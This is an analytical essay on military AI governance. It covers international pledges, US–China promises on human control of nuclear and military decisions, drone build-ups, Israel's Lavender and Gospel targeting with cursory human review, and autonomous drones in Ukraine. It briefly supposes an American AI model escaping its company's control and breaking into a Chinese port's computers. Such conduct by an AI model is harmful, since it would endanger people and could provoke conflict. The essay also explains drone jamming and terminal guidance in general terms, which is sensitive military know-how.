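The study by Grantland and colleagues describes no case in which a pledge led a government to rewrite a policy, tighten a review or cancel a weapon. This is weak evidence that no pledge had such an effect, because the students were studying attitudes towards military AI, not the effects of pledges. They also left out the smaller endorsers, where a pledge could plausibly have mattered most. A defence ministry with few AI specialists might well adopt another country's testing rules if it were given them. The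 Pentagon had begun to provide this kind of help at the 2024 meeting, where the chief designer of its online toolkit for responsible AI took delegates through it. The process stopped within about a year, so the working groups had little time to show results.

The study also does not count how many governments have a policy on military AI. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, say only that states are fielding the technology under "a patchwork of haphazard policies—if any".

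The nuclear clause can be tested more directly. The United States endorsed it in Seoul in 2024. The following year, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States voted against it, as did Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit. These votes don't show that either government has given AI control of its nuclear weapons, and each may have objected to the forum or to other parts of the resolution. But the resolution was non-binding, like the Seoul pledge, so a government that was committed to the pledge should have found it fairly easy to repeat.

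### Why states refused to sign

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma": they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries carry on. In the earlier payoff example, they fear the 0 that a state gets when it restrains itself and its rival builds. Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gives a similar explanation for the American and Chinese refusals. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin says each country worries that others will break rules that nobody can verify. Jin adds that China is catching up and wants room to develop its own systems. This is Jin's analysis, and China's official statement does not mention it. At the summit, the Chinese delegate said that weapons must always remain under human control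 and that China would not join an arms race.

The fear of being cheated makes more sense for a weapons ban than for these pledges. An army that trains its operators and keeps records of what its software did is not obviously weaker than one that does neither. Testing is the main exception, because a rival that skips it can field its drones sooner. But that lead may not be worth much if the drones fail or hit the rival's own troops. A government may also worry more about the next pledge than the current one, since supporters openly hope that voluntary norms will become binding.

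Grantland and colleagues say that China declined to sign the A Coruña text because the United States had refused. That is doubtful, since China also declined to sign in Seoul, where the United States signed.

Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should keep holding the summits whether or not the great powers take part, and use them to help each other adopt AI safely. This proposal has some merit, because an army that wants reliable weapons benefits from another country's experience of testing them, whatever its rivals do. RSIS adds that a future summit should focus on putting safeguards into practice and may not need to produce another text, but in February 2026 it was unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

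Even among the middle powers, support is uneven near Russia. Five of the European Union's 27 members are missing from the Spanish list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four had just left the landmine treaty because of Russia. They may have feared limits on their armies or wanted to avoid annoying Washington, which they rely on for protection. But Finland, which also left the landmine treaty and has a longer border with Russia than any of them, endorsed the text.

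## The United States and China: promises and build-up together

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text, but their leaders have made promises to each other about AI. Two American presidents discussed the subject with Xi Jinping between November 2024 and November 2026. Over the same period, both countries kept building forces of drones and other uncrewed weapons.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

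Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments published the nuclear commitment in almost the same words, which makes it hard for either to deny, but they included no definitions and no way to check compliance.

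The Lima wording is narrower than the nuclear clause China refused to endorse in Seoul two months earlier. The Seoul clause also covered actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would apply to software that tells a president an attack has begun. The Lima wording does not clearly cover such software. Chinese officials may have accepted the narrower text after rejecting the broader one because they wanted to leave room for AI in early warning, or they may have objected to the Seoul forum more than to the clause.

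Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese academic account, credits the visit with making AI talks more pragmatic. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the American think tank CSIS, is less positive, concluding that Xi wanted to extend the two countries' trade truce, gain time and prevent new export controls.

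American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, just before Xi travelled to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit then produced two agreements, one to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and the other to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government wrote "AI". According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new name. The name is a minor matter, but the White House had announced an agreement that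 the Chinese government ignored within a day.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The table compares what the two governments reported after each of the three meetings that produced a specific promise.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
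| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same, under a different name |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions, and AI does not carry out "major military actions" autonomously | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control; no military commitment |

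### What Bessent's words cover

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways. He said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement covers every military decision, the second only major actions, and the third only the start of a major operation.

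The announcement did not define "major." An invasion or a large missile strike would surely count, but dangerous events often start small. For example, a Chinese uncrewed boat and an American one could meet near a disputed reef, and one could fire because its software mistakes a sharp turn for an attack. Neither government would call a single burst of gunfire a major military action, though it might lead to one. The threshold therefore leaves out the kind of accident that both governments should most want to avoid. It would also leave out most individual attacks by drones that hunt for vehicles.

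"Involved" is just as loose. If an admiral orders a blockade on Monday and thousands of drones select which ships to attack for the rest of the week without human approval, the operation satisfies the third version because a human launched it. The first version would require someone to take part each time a drone selects a ship. But an officer who approves every target the software proposes, after a few seconds on each, is also involved.

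The Pentagon has for years had a stricter rule than what Trump promised Xi, at least on the loosest reading of that promise. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it sets no minimum size for the operation.

It is also unclear whether China thinks it made a promise. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military uses. Trump was vaguer than Bessent. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented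 summit* (2026) reports only that Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

Xi may have accepted the military commitment in private and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more specific. The commitment fits China's statements elsewhere, as its delegate at A Coruña had called for weapons to stay under human control. But China has not publicly bound itself to Bessent's version, so the United States could hardly accuse it of breaking a promise. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned a joint text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

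Bessent is also an odd person to announce a rule for armies. He has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, so he may well know what the leaders said, but he commands no forces. If the defence secretary gave the same words as an order, American officers would have to work out what "major" meant.

Both governments could easily remove some of this doubt when Trump and Xi meet again, which they are due to do in Miami in mid-December. Publishing the same sentence, as they did in Lima, would at least establish that China agrees. Inspection is less likely. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, so any checks would probably have to come from a bilateral deal.

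For now, the understanding depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump assured Xi their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Jervis's point about successors applies even more to an oral understanding than to a treaty.

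### A channel for incidents

The incident channel requires less of the two governments than the Shenzhen understanding and may prove more useful. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the channel was still under development on 12 November and would cover serious incidents involving either country's AI models. The governments also plan to compare how they test advanced models. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

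Suppose an American company loses control of a model that then breaks into computers at a Chinese port. Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick message saying it was an accident could prevent retaliation if they believed it, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The message would be more believable if it included something an attacker would not give away, such as the technical details needed to shut the model out.

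Governments also dislike admitting accidents to a rival. For more than a decade, the Soviet Union blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on contaminated meat, and an AI company might press its government to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure. Governments are most likely to send warnings through the channel when the other side is about to discover the problem anyway.

The two militaries would probably handle a collision between armed drones through their own lines of communication. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Past experience is discouraging. Beijing cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In February 2023, China's defence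 minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. That seems right, because officials who use a communication line every month will notice when it goes quiet, and are more likely to know the person at the other end. But regular contact doesn't remove the political reason for refusing a call. Beijing has treated contact between the armed forces as something it can withhold to show displeasure, and its displeasure is greatest during a crisis.

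### AI in nuclear command

A country's nuclear command system consists of the sensors, communications and procedures its leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. AI could help interpret satellite data, suggest options to a president or, in the extreme case, launch missiles itself. Of these uses, the Lima statement clearly excludes only automatic launch.

There are good reasons to believe this promise. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up his most consequential power, and a single fault could destroy his own country. The Chinese Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army, and an American president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. A 2022 Pentagon review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop", and in December 2024 Congress wrote into law that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action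 in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Each country can expect restraint from the other without inspections, because a cheater would mainly endanger itself.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an American strike killed its leaders. Once the system was activated in a crisis, a few officers in a bunker could launch the remaining missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. By most accounts, the designers considered a version without officers and rejected it. Even a government that badly feared a disarming strike kept people in the system, though it gave them much less to decide.

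China has more reason than the United States to fear such a strike. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China has also said since 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first, so its forces have to survive an attack before they can respond. China could lose something by giving up automatic retaliation, but probably not much, because mobile missiles, submarines and a clear line of succession serve the same purpose with less risk of an accidental war.

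An aggressive government would accept the Lima promise almost as readily as a peaceful one, because neither wants software to start a nuclear war. That makes the promise believable, but by Kydd's standard a promise so easy to make reveals little about the government that makes it. American planners can rely on China to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons and still learn nothing about its plans for drones.

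The promise might still do some good. A government that believed its rival was automating nuclear launch might feel it had to do the same, a pressure Robert Work worried faster machines would create in ordinary warfare. Officials who oppose automation can now cite a commitment that their own leader made. These benefits are modest because neither country seems to have had a serious plan for automatic launch.

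Early warning is a more practical concern, because a leader can keep formal control of the decision and still depend on software for the facts. Suppose a country comes under nuclear attack on one day in a million, and its warning software detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, the software would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any alarm would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. A president with ten minutes to decide might hear that the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time and wrongly conclude that the attack is almost certainly real.

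In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An AI system that combined many sources into one confident assessment might have given him less reason to doubt the warning. It might also have avoided the error, which sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused. Whether AI makes early warning safer depends on how militaries test it and present its results, and the Lima statement addresses neither.

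The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen could provide a forum for these questions. Reuters reports that they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Putin added that nobody would be forced to comply.

### The build-up in the United States

On 30 September 2026, five days after Xi left Washington, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated 30 November, eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting. Under the memo's timetable, the Pentagon will discuss new purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December, propose a commander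 to Trump by 7 January and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

Creating a command of this kind requires a law, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass one. The officials in charge evidently intend to create much of the command either way, so Congress is a weaker check on the project than the legal requirement suggests.

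The command follows an earlier project, Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline, the Pentagon had reportedly received only hundreds. The work then went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The request for the new group was $54.6 billion, roughly a hundred times Replicator's budget of about $500 million a year, though part of the increase came from regrouping budget items.

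None of this breaks the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it. A general would still order each major operation, however many drones took part. But a force that sends out tens of thousands of drones cannot assign an attentive operator to each one, so commanders will feel more pressure to let the machines choose targets as the force grows. The money and deadlines therefore encourage the kind of autonomy that Bessent's first version would restrict.

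### The build-up in China

Chinese leaders have announced their intentions openly. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Xi told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities. At a Beijing parade in September 2025, the armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines. China has also launched the *Sichuan*, a large amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult, which many analysts expect to carry drones.

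China does not publish a budget for drones or military AI. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, then researchers at Georgetown University, found 343 contracts for AI equipment in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. They estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that estimate is now old and leaves out secret contracts. China's official defence budget for 2025 was 1.78 trillion yuan (about $246 billion), 7.2 per cent more than the year before, but the Pentagon thinks real spending is much higher.

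A foreign officer watching the parade also could not tell which drones needed a pilot and which could seek out targets on their own. American planners therefore have to guess, and a planner who underestimates the Chinese programme will face more blame than one who overestimates it. Chinese planners can read much more about the American programme in budget documents and the trade press, but what they read is hardly reassuring.

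### Chip restrictions

The United States also tries to slow China's progress directly. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. He called it the second tier of Nvidia's products.

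American officials have a serious argument for these controls. A chip that can train a medical model can also train targeting software, and once the chip is in China, nobody outside can make sure it is used only for medicine. Better chips might also help Chinese hackers. Bessent defended the American lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

But the controls make promises harder to believe. To Beijing, a country that talks about shared safety while trying to hold back its rival's technology looks more interested in superiority than restraint. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected it to tighten its controls further, which it did. Bessent's argument also has the problem Jervis saw in the French statement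 of 1930, since the two countries cannot both protect themselves by being ahead of the other.

Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s even under licence. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If the effort succeeds, Washington will lose much of its leverage and a useful source of information about China's computing power. If China stays behind, its government has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the gap. The export controls may still be worthwhile for the military advantage they bring, but they make diplomacy harder in either case.

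### How far this is a security dilemma

Officials on each side cite the other as their reason for arming. Hicks said that Replicator would help to overcome "the PRC's biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. In its 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of provoking competition among the major powers and warned that China could fall a technological generation behind. Both fears have some basis, since China has the larger navy by number of ships and the United States wants to stay ahead in technology.

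In a pure security dilemma, however, both states would be content with things as they are if they felt safe. That is doubtful here because China claims Taiwan, which governs itself. In the same white paper, China refused to rule out force to bring Taiwan under its rule. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, to gain time for other forces to arrive. Each side understands the other's plan fairly well, and better information about intentions might only confirm that they disagree about who should govern the island.

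As in the worked example, the outcome depends on what China would do if the United States held back. If China mainly wants to stop Taiwan from declaring independence, it may prefer mutual restraint, and the two countries are in a Stag Hunt, where reassurance could lead both to hold back. If it means to take the island by force once it can, its best outcome is to build while the United States holds back, and no American gesture will change that. The *Sichuan* and its drones are consistent with either aim. Xinhua reports that Trump told Xi the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. That assurance would help in the first case but might encourage an attack in the second.

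Cheap drones could make Taiwan easier to defend. An invasion fleet has to cross about 130 kilometres of open water at the narrowest point, in large ships that are hard to hide. The new American command's mission statement includes "winning the cost exchange", which is close to Jervis's question about how many dollars of defence it takes to offset a dollar of attack. If a few hundred cheap drones can sink a ship that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the defender gains. But China, whose factories can make far more drones, could use swarms of its own to exhaust Taiwan's air defences before a landing, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

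Domestic politics also explains some of the build-up. Vincent describes the new command largely as a fix for organisational problems that have kept the American armed forces from adopting cheap drones in large numbers, and the memo sets deadlines for career paths and purchasing powers. The wars in Ukraine and Iran would have given the Pentagon reasons for most of these changes even if China had stopped buying drones. Once the command exists, its officers will also benefit from a high estimate of the Chinese threat, as the directors of the Soviet germ programme benefited from a high estimate of the American threat.

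Before the May summit, officials in Trump's administration worked to weaken the case for better relations with China, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The State Department, for example, sanctioned three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces. The officials were pursuing their own policy, but the firms' help to Iran was also a real grievance.

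Relations between the two leaders were unusually warm in 2026, which allows a rough test of whether mutual fear is the main reason for the build-up. Xi even met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng says he had never done for a foreign leader. If fear were the main reason, the build-up should have slowed, but on the American side it did not. This is weak evidence, because armies plan purchases years ahead and a friendly meeting commits neither government to anything. Official Chinese defence spending had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, with no sudden jump in response to American programmes. Fear of the other side probably makes both countries build faster and reveal less, but even without it, the dispute over Taiwan and the evident usefulness of drones would keep them building.

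The United States and China may one day fight over Taiwan, but neither government wants a software fault to start the war. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, such as not simulating attacks on each other, and their navies reviewed incidents together every year for the rest of the Cold War. A similar agreement for uncrewed boats and aircraft would cover the small encounters that Bessent's word "major" leaves out. Each navy could also see whether the other's craft kept their distance, without having to inspect their software.

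## Restraint in wartime: target selection in Gaza and autonomous drones in Ukraine

While the United States and China are arming for a war that may never happen, Israel, Ukraine and Russia have used AI in wars they were already fighting. An army has the most reason to relax its own limits during a war. The Israeli military kept its rule that people choose the targets, but some of its intelligence officers say they spent only seconds on each target in Gaza. Ukraine and Russia have started testing drones that pick their final target without human input.

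### How the Israeli programs found targets

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ran Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people. In the bombing campaign that followed, Israeli analysts used two programs to look for targets. Common Dreams reports that the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) marked buildings, dozens in a single day, and Lavender marked people.

The Gospel, an Israeli military program, combines data from many sources and suggests buildings that an armed group may be using. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say they first used it in a 2021 operation. Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF at the time, later said the program had produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

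+972 Magazine (2024), run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published the fullest account of Lavender, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that programmers gave Lavender data on people they already believed to be members of Hamas's armed wing or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned which traits these people shared, such as changing phones often or belonging to a chat group with a known militant. It then searched surveillance data for those traits and, as Fortune (2024) reports, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers treated people above a certain score as suspected militants. Changing the cutoff changed the length of the list of suspects, which at one point had as many as 37,000 names.

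The score measured how closely a person resembled militants, and innocent people can resemble them too. A police officer or a militant's cousin may have similar phone records, and someone may be using a phone that a militant used to own. Fortune reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, so the program may have learned to flag people like them.

Before the war, the army had bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior, and officers had to build the case against each one by hand. After 7 October it treated every member of the armed wings as a target, which made far too many to research by hand. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," an intelligence officer says in Ynetnews. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred names Lavender had produced and found that about nine in ten were right. The army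 then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A source in the extract published by Longreads (2024) says officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they got home. Democracy Now!, which interviewed the investigation's author, Yuval Abraham, describes the program as designed to help the army hit them at night, when they were with their families. One officer said he could approve a strike expected to kill 15 to 20 civilians if the target was low-ranking, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). He also said the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people. The army's self-interest put civilians at greater risk, because the cheaper bombs were unguided and could bring down a whole building.

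### The military's denial

The IDF rejects this account. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants it could attack. Its longer statement, last updated in October 2026, describes three decisions, all made by people. An analyst independently examines the evidence and identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm for that strike alone. Under these rules, neither program can be the only basis for choosing a target.

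UPI (2024) found it unclear what distinction the army was drawing. Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets. The army had described its tools differently before the Lavender story appeared. In November 2023 it acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

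The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did. An army can have a careful written procedure and still have staff who skip most of it when their superiors demand more targets.

The officers' evidence has gaps too. Fortune could not verify it, and the Guardian's version of the story relied on the same six officers. In December 2024, the New York Times provided some independent support when it reported on an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The IDF acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said it still followed the law. The order is consistent with the six officers' account of permitted civilian deaths, but it does not confirm the 20-second checks, for which they are still the main evidence.

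### Approving every target and deciding very little

Human approval of every target can remove few errors or most of them, depending on what the officer checks. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and, as in the army's sample, 100 of them are not militants. If the officer checks only that each target is a man, and ten of the 100 mistakes are women, he removes those ten and leaves 90 wrong names out of 990, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 9. An officer who caught 90 of the mistakes would leave 10 wrong names out of 910, or about 1 per cent.

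The quick check is attractive because it saves time. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At two hours a name, a hundred analysts working full time would need more than four months. A large army could probably find a hundred analysts, but with the slower check it would have bombed far fewer people in the opening weeks.

The IDF's three approvals are a safeguard if each person examines the evidence independently. But if the intelligence officer assumes that the analyst has checked it, and the commander assumes that both of them have, all three approvals depend on the same 20-second check. +972 reported that officers treated Lavender's results "as if it were a human decision", which would have made this more likely.

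The estimate of civilian deaths could be just as unreliable. +972 reported that the army often based it on how many people had left a neighbourhood. If half had gone, the software counted five people in a house where ten normally lived, and nobody checked the house. Relatives sheltering there could make the real number much higher. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* gives some support for this account, because in May 2024 its researchers found data, apparently put online by the army by mistake, that seemed to come from systems for tracking evacuation and projecting civilian harm in particular areas. A commander who conscientiously weighed the harm to civilians may therefore still have been relying on a poor estimate.

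An army could test whether its officers are exercising judgement by counting how often they reject a target. If 10 per cent of the names on a list are known to be wrong and officers reject almost none, the review isn't working. The army could also have a second team recheck some of the approved names without knowing what the first had decided. The IDF's statement doesn't include figures for either check or for how long a review takes.

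Campaigners for meaningful human control want the law to deal with this kind of approval, but the CCW experts' September text seems to leave it out.

### Phone calls on Microsoft's servers

Some of the intelligence behind Israeli strikes came from intercepted phone calls. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, described how Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the American National Security Agency, stored the calls. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area on Azure, the company's cloud platform. The unit could then store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Israeli sources said the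 goal was "a million calls an hour".

Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equal to about 200 million hours of audio. It is not clear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

An intelligence service that stores everyone's calls no longer needs to suspect someone before it collects evidence. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army needed to arrest somebody and lacked a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the stored calls. Other sources said the calls had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Three said the unit had used the calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza. ScheerPost (2025) reports that officers looked at calls made by people in the immediate vicinity, which could in principle help them avoid killing bystanders. It also reports that the unit trained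 a tool like ChatGPT on intercepted calls and messages to understand colloquial Arabic.

Earlier in 2025, Microsoft reviewed its sales to the Israeli defence ministry and found "no evidence to date" that the army had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. After the August story, the IDF said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Microsoft announced on 25 September that preliminary evidence supported the investigation and that it had disabled some of the unit's services (Reuters, 2025). Davies and Abraham (2025) wrote in *Israel/OPT* that the company had told Israeli officials that the unit had violated its terms of service.

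The IDF's denial may have relied on a narrow meaning of "working with", since a customer can store data on a company's servers without help from its staff. But the denial left a false impression, which the army's supplier corrected within two months. That is a reason to read the IDF's statements about Lavender just as narrowly, but does not show that they are untrue.

Microsoft's withdrawal was limited, and a supplier's refusal does little if the customer can easily find another. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* reports that the company cut off particular subscriptions for cloud storage and AI but kept providing cybersecurity. Amnesty International points out that Microsoft still supplies the defence ministry with other products, including for military purposes. According to the Guardian, the unit seems to have moved the calls out of the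 Netherlands within days of the August story, and planned to put them on Amazon's servers.

Microsoft also monitored its customer poorly until outsiders helped. It could see how much storage the ministry was buying and where, but it did not look at what the ministry had stored. It acted after journalists had obtained its internal documents, employees had protested, and investors had asked questions. In 2022, Israel's justice ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead courts to restrict such services, but the project went ahead.

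### Jamming and the last stretch of a drone's flight

Most small attack drones in Ukraine send camera video to a pilot by radio, and the pilot steers them by radio too. A jammer drowns out the steering commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

Jamming works best at the end of the flight, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it. The jammer is 20 times closer, so its signal is 400 times stronger at the drone. A pilot may therefore fly most of the way without trouble and lose control in the last few seconds.

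With last-stretch guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the radio link works. A small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each frame of video and steers towards it, even after the link fails. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment told Channel 24, a Ukrainian broadcaster, in August 2026 that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish an attack this way.

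Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army that gave up the software would need about five times as many drones to hit as many targets.

Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy. Some trail a hair-thin optical cable for many kilometres, and jammers cannot interfere with the signal inside it. People have very different roles in the four methods.

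| How the drone is steered | Who chooses the target | What jamming does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio | The pilot, to the end | Often cuts the link near the target |
| Optical cable | The pilot, to the end | Nothing |
| Last-stretch guidance | The pilot, before the link fails | Little, once the drone has locked on |
| Autonomous selection | Software, within what the operator set | Nothing, if the drone also navigates by camera |

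Each army has copied the other's drone technology. Russia was the first to use cable drones widely, in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Ukrainian companies were early with guidance for the last stretch of a drone's flight, and Russia developed its own. Ukraine has also built a version of the Molniya ("Lightning"), a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone.

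Cables keep a pilot in control of a drone until impact, and an army at war adopted them in large numbers because they worked. But a cable can snag or break, its weight reduces the explosives the drone can carry, and it limits how far the drone can fly. Cables are therefore of little use against targets deep behind the front, where autonomous software is most useful.

### A drone that chose its own target

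On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that software would choose what to hit there. The drone compared the ground below with stored pictures to stay on course. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that its makers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

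The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, containing terrain pictures and code for recognising particular kinds of object. The missing antennas alone would prove little, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need one either. The case for autonomy therefore depends mainly on the code, which Ukrainian officials and experts examined. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people did not appear in the article. The account is probably right, but it comes largely from one side of the war.

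It is also unclear whether the September text from Geneva would cover the drone. That text excludes attacks in which a person has chosen the particular target. Russia could argue that a person chose the petrol station and software chose only the exact point of impact. Ukraine could answer that the target was the propane tank, which software chose. Either way, nobody was watching as the drone arrived, so nobody could have called off the attack on seeing people nearby.

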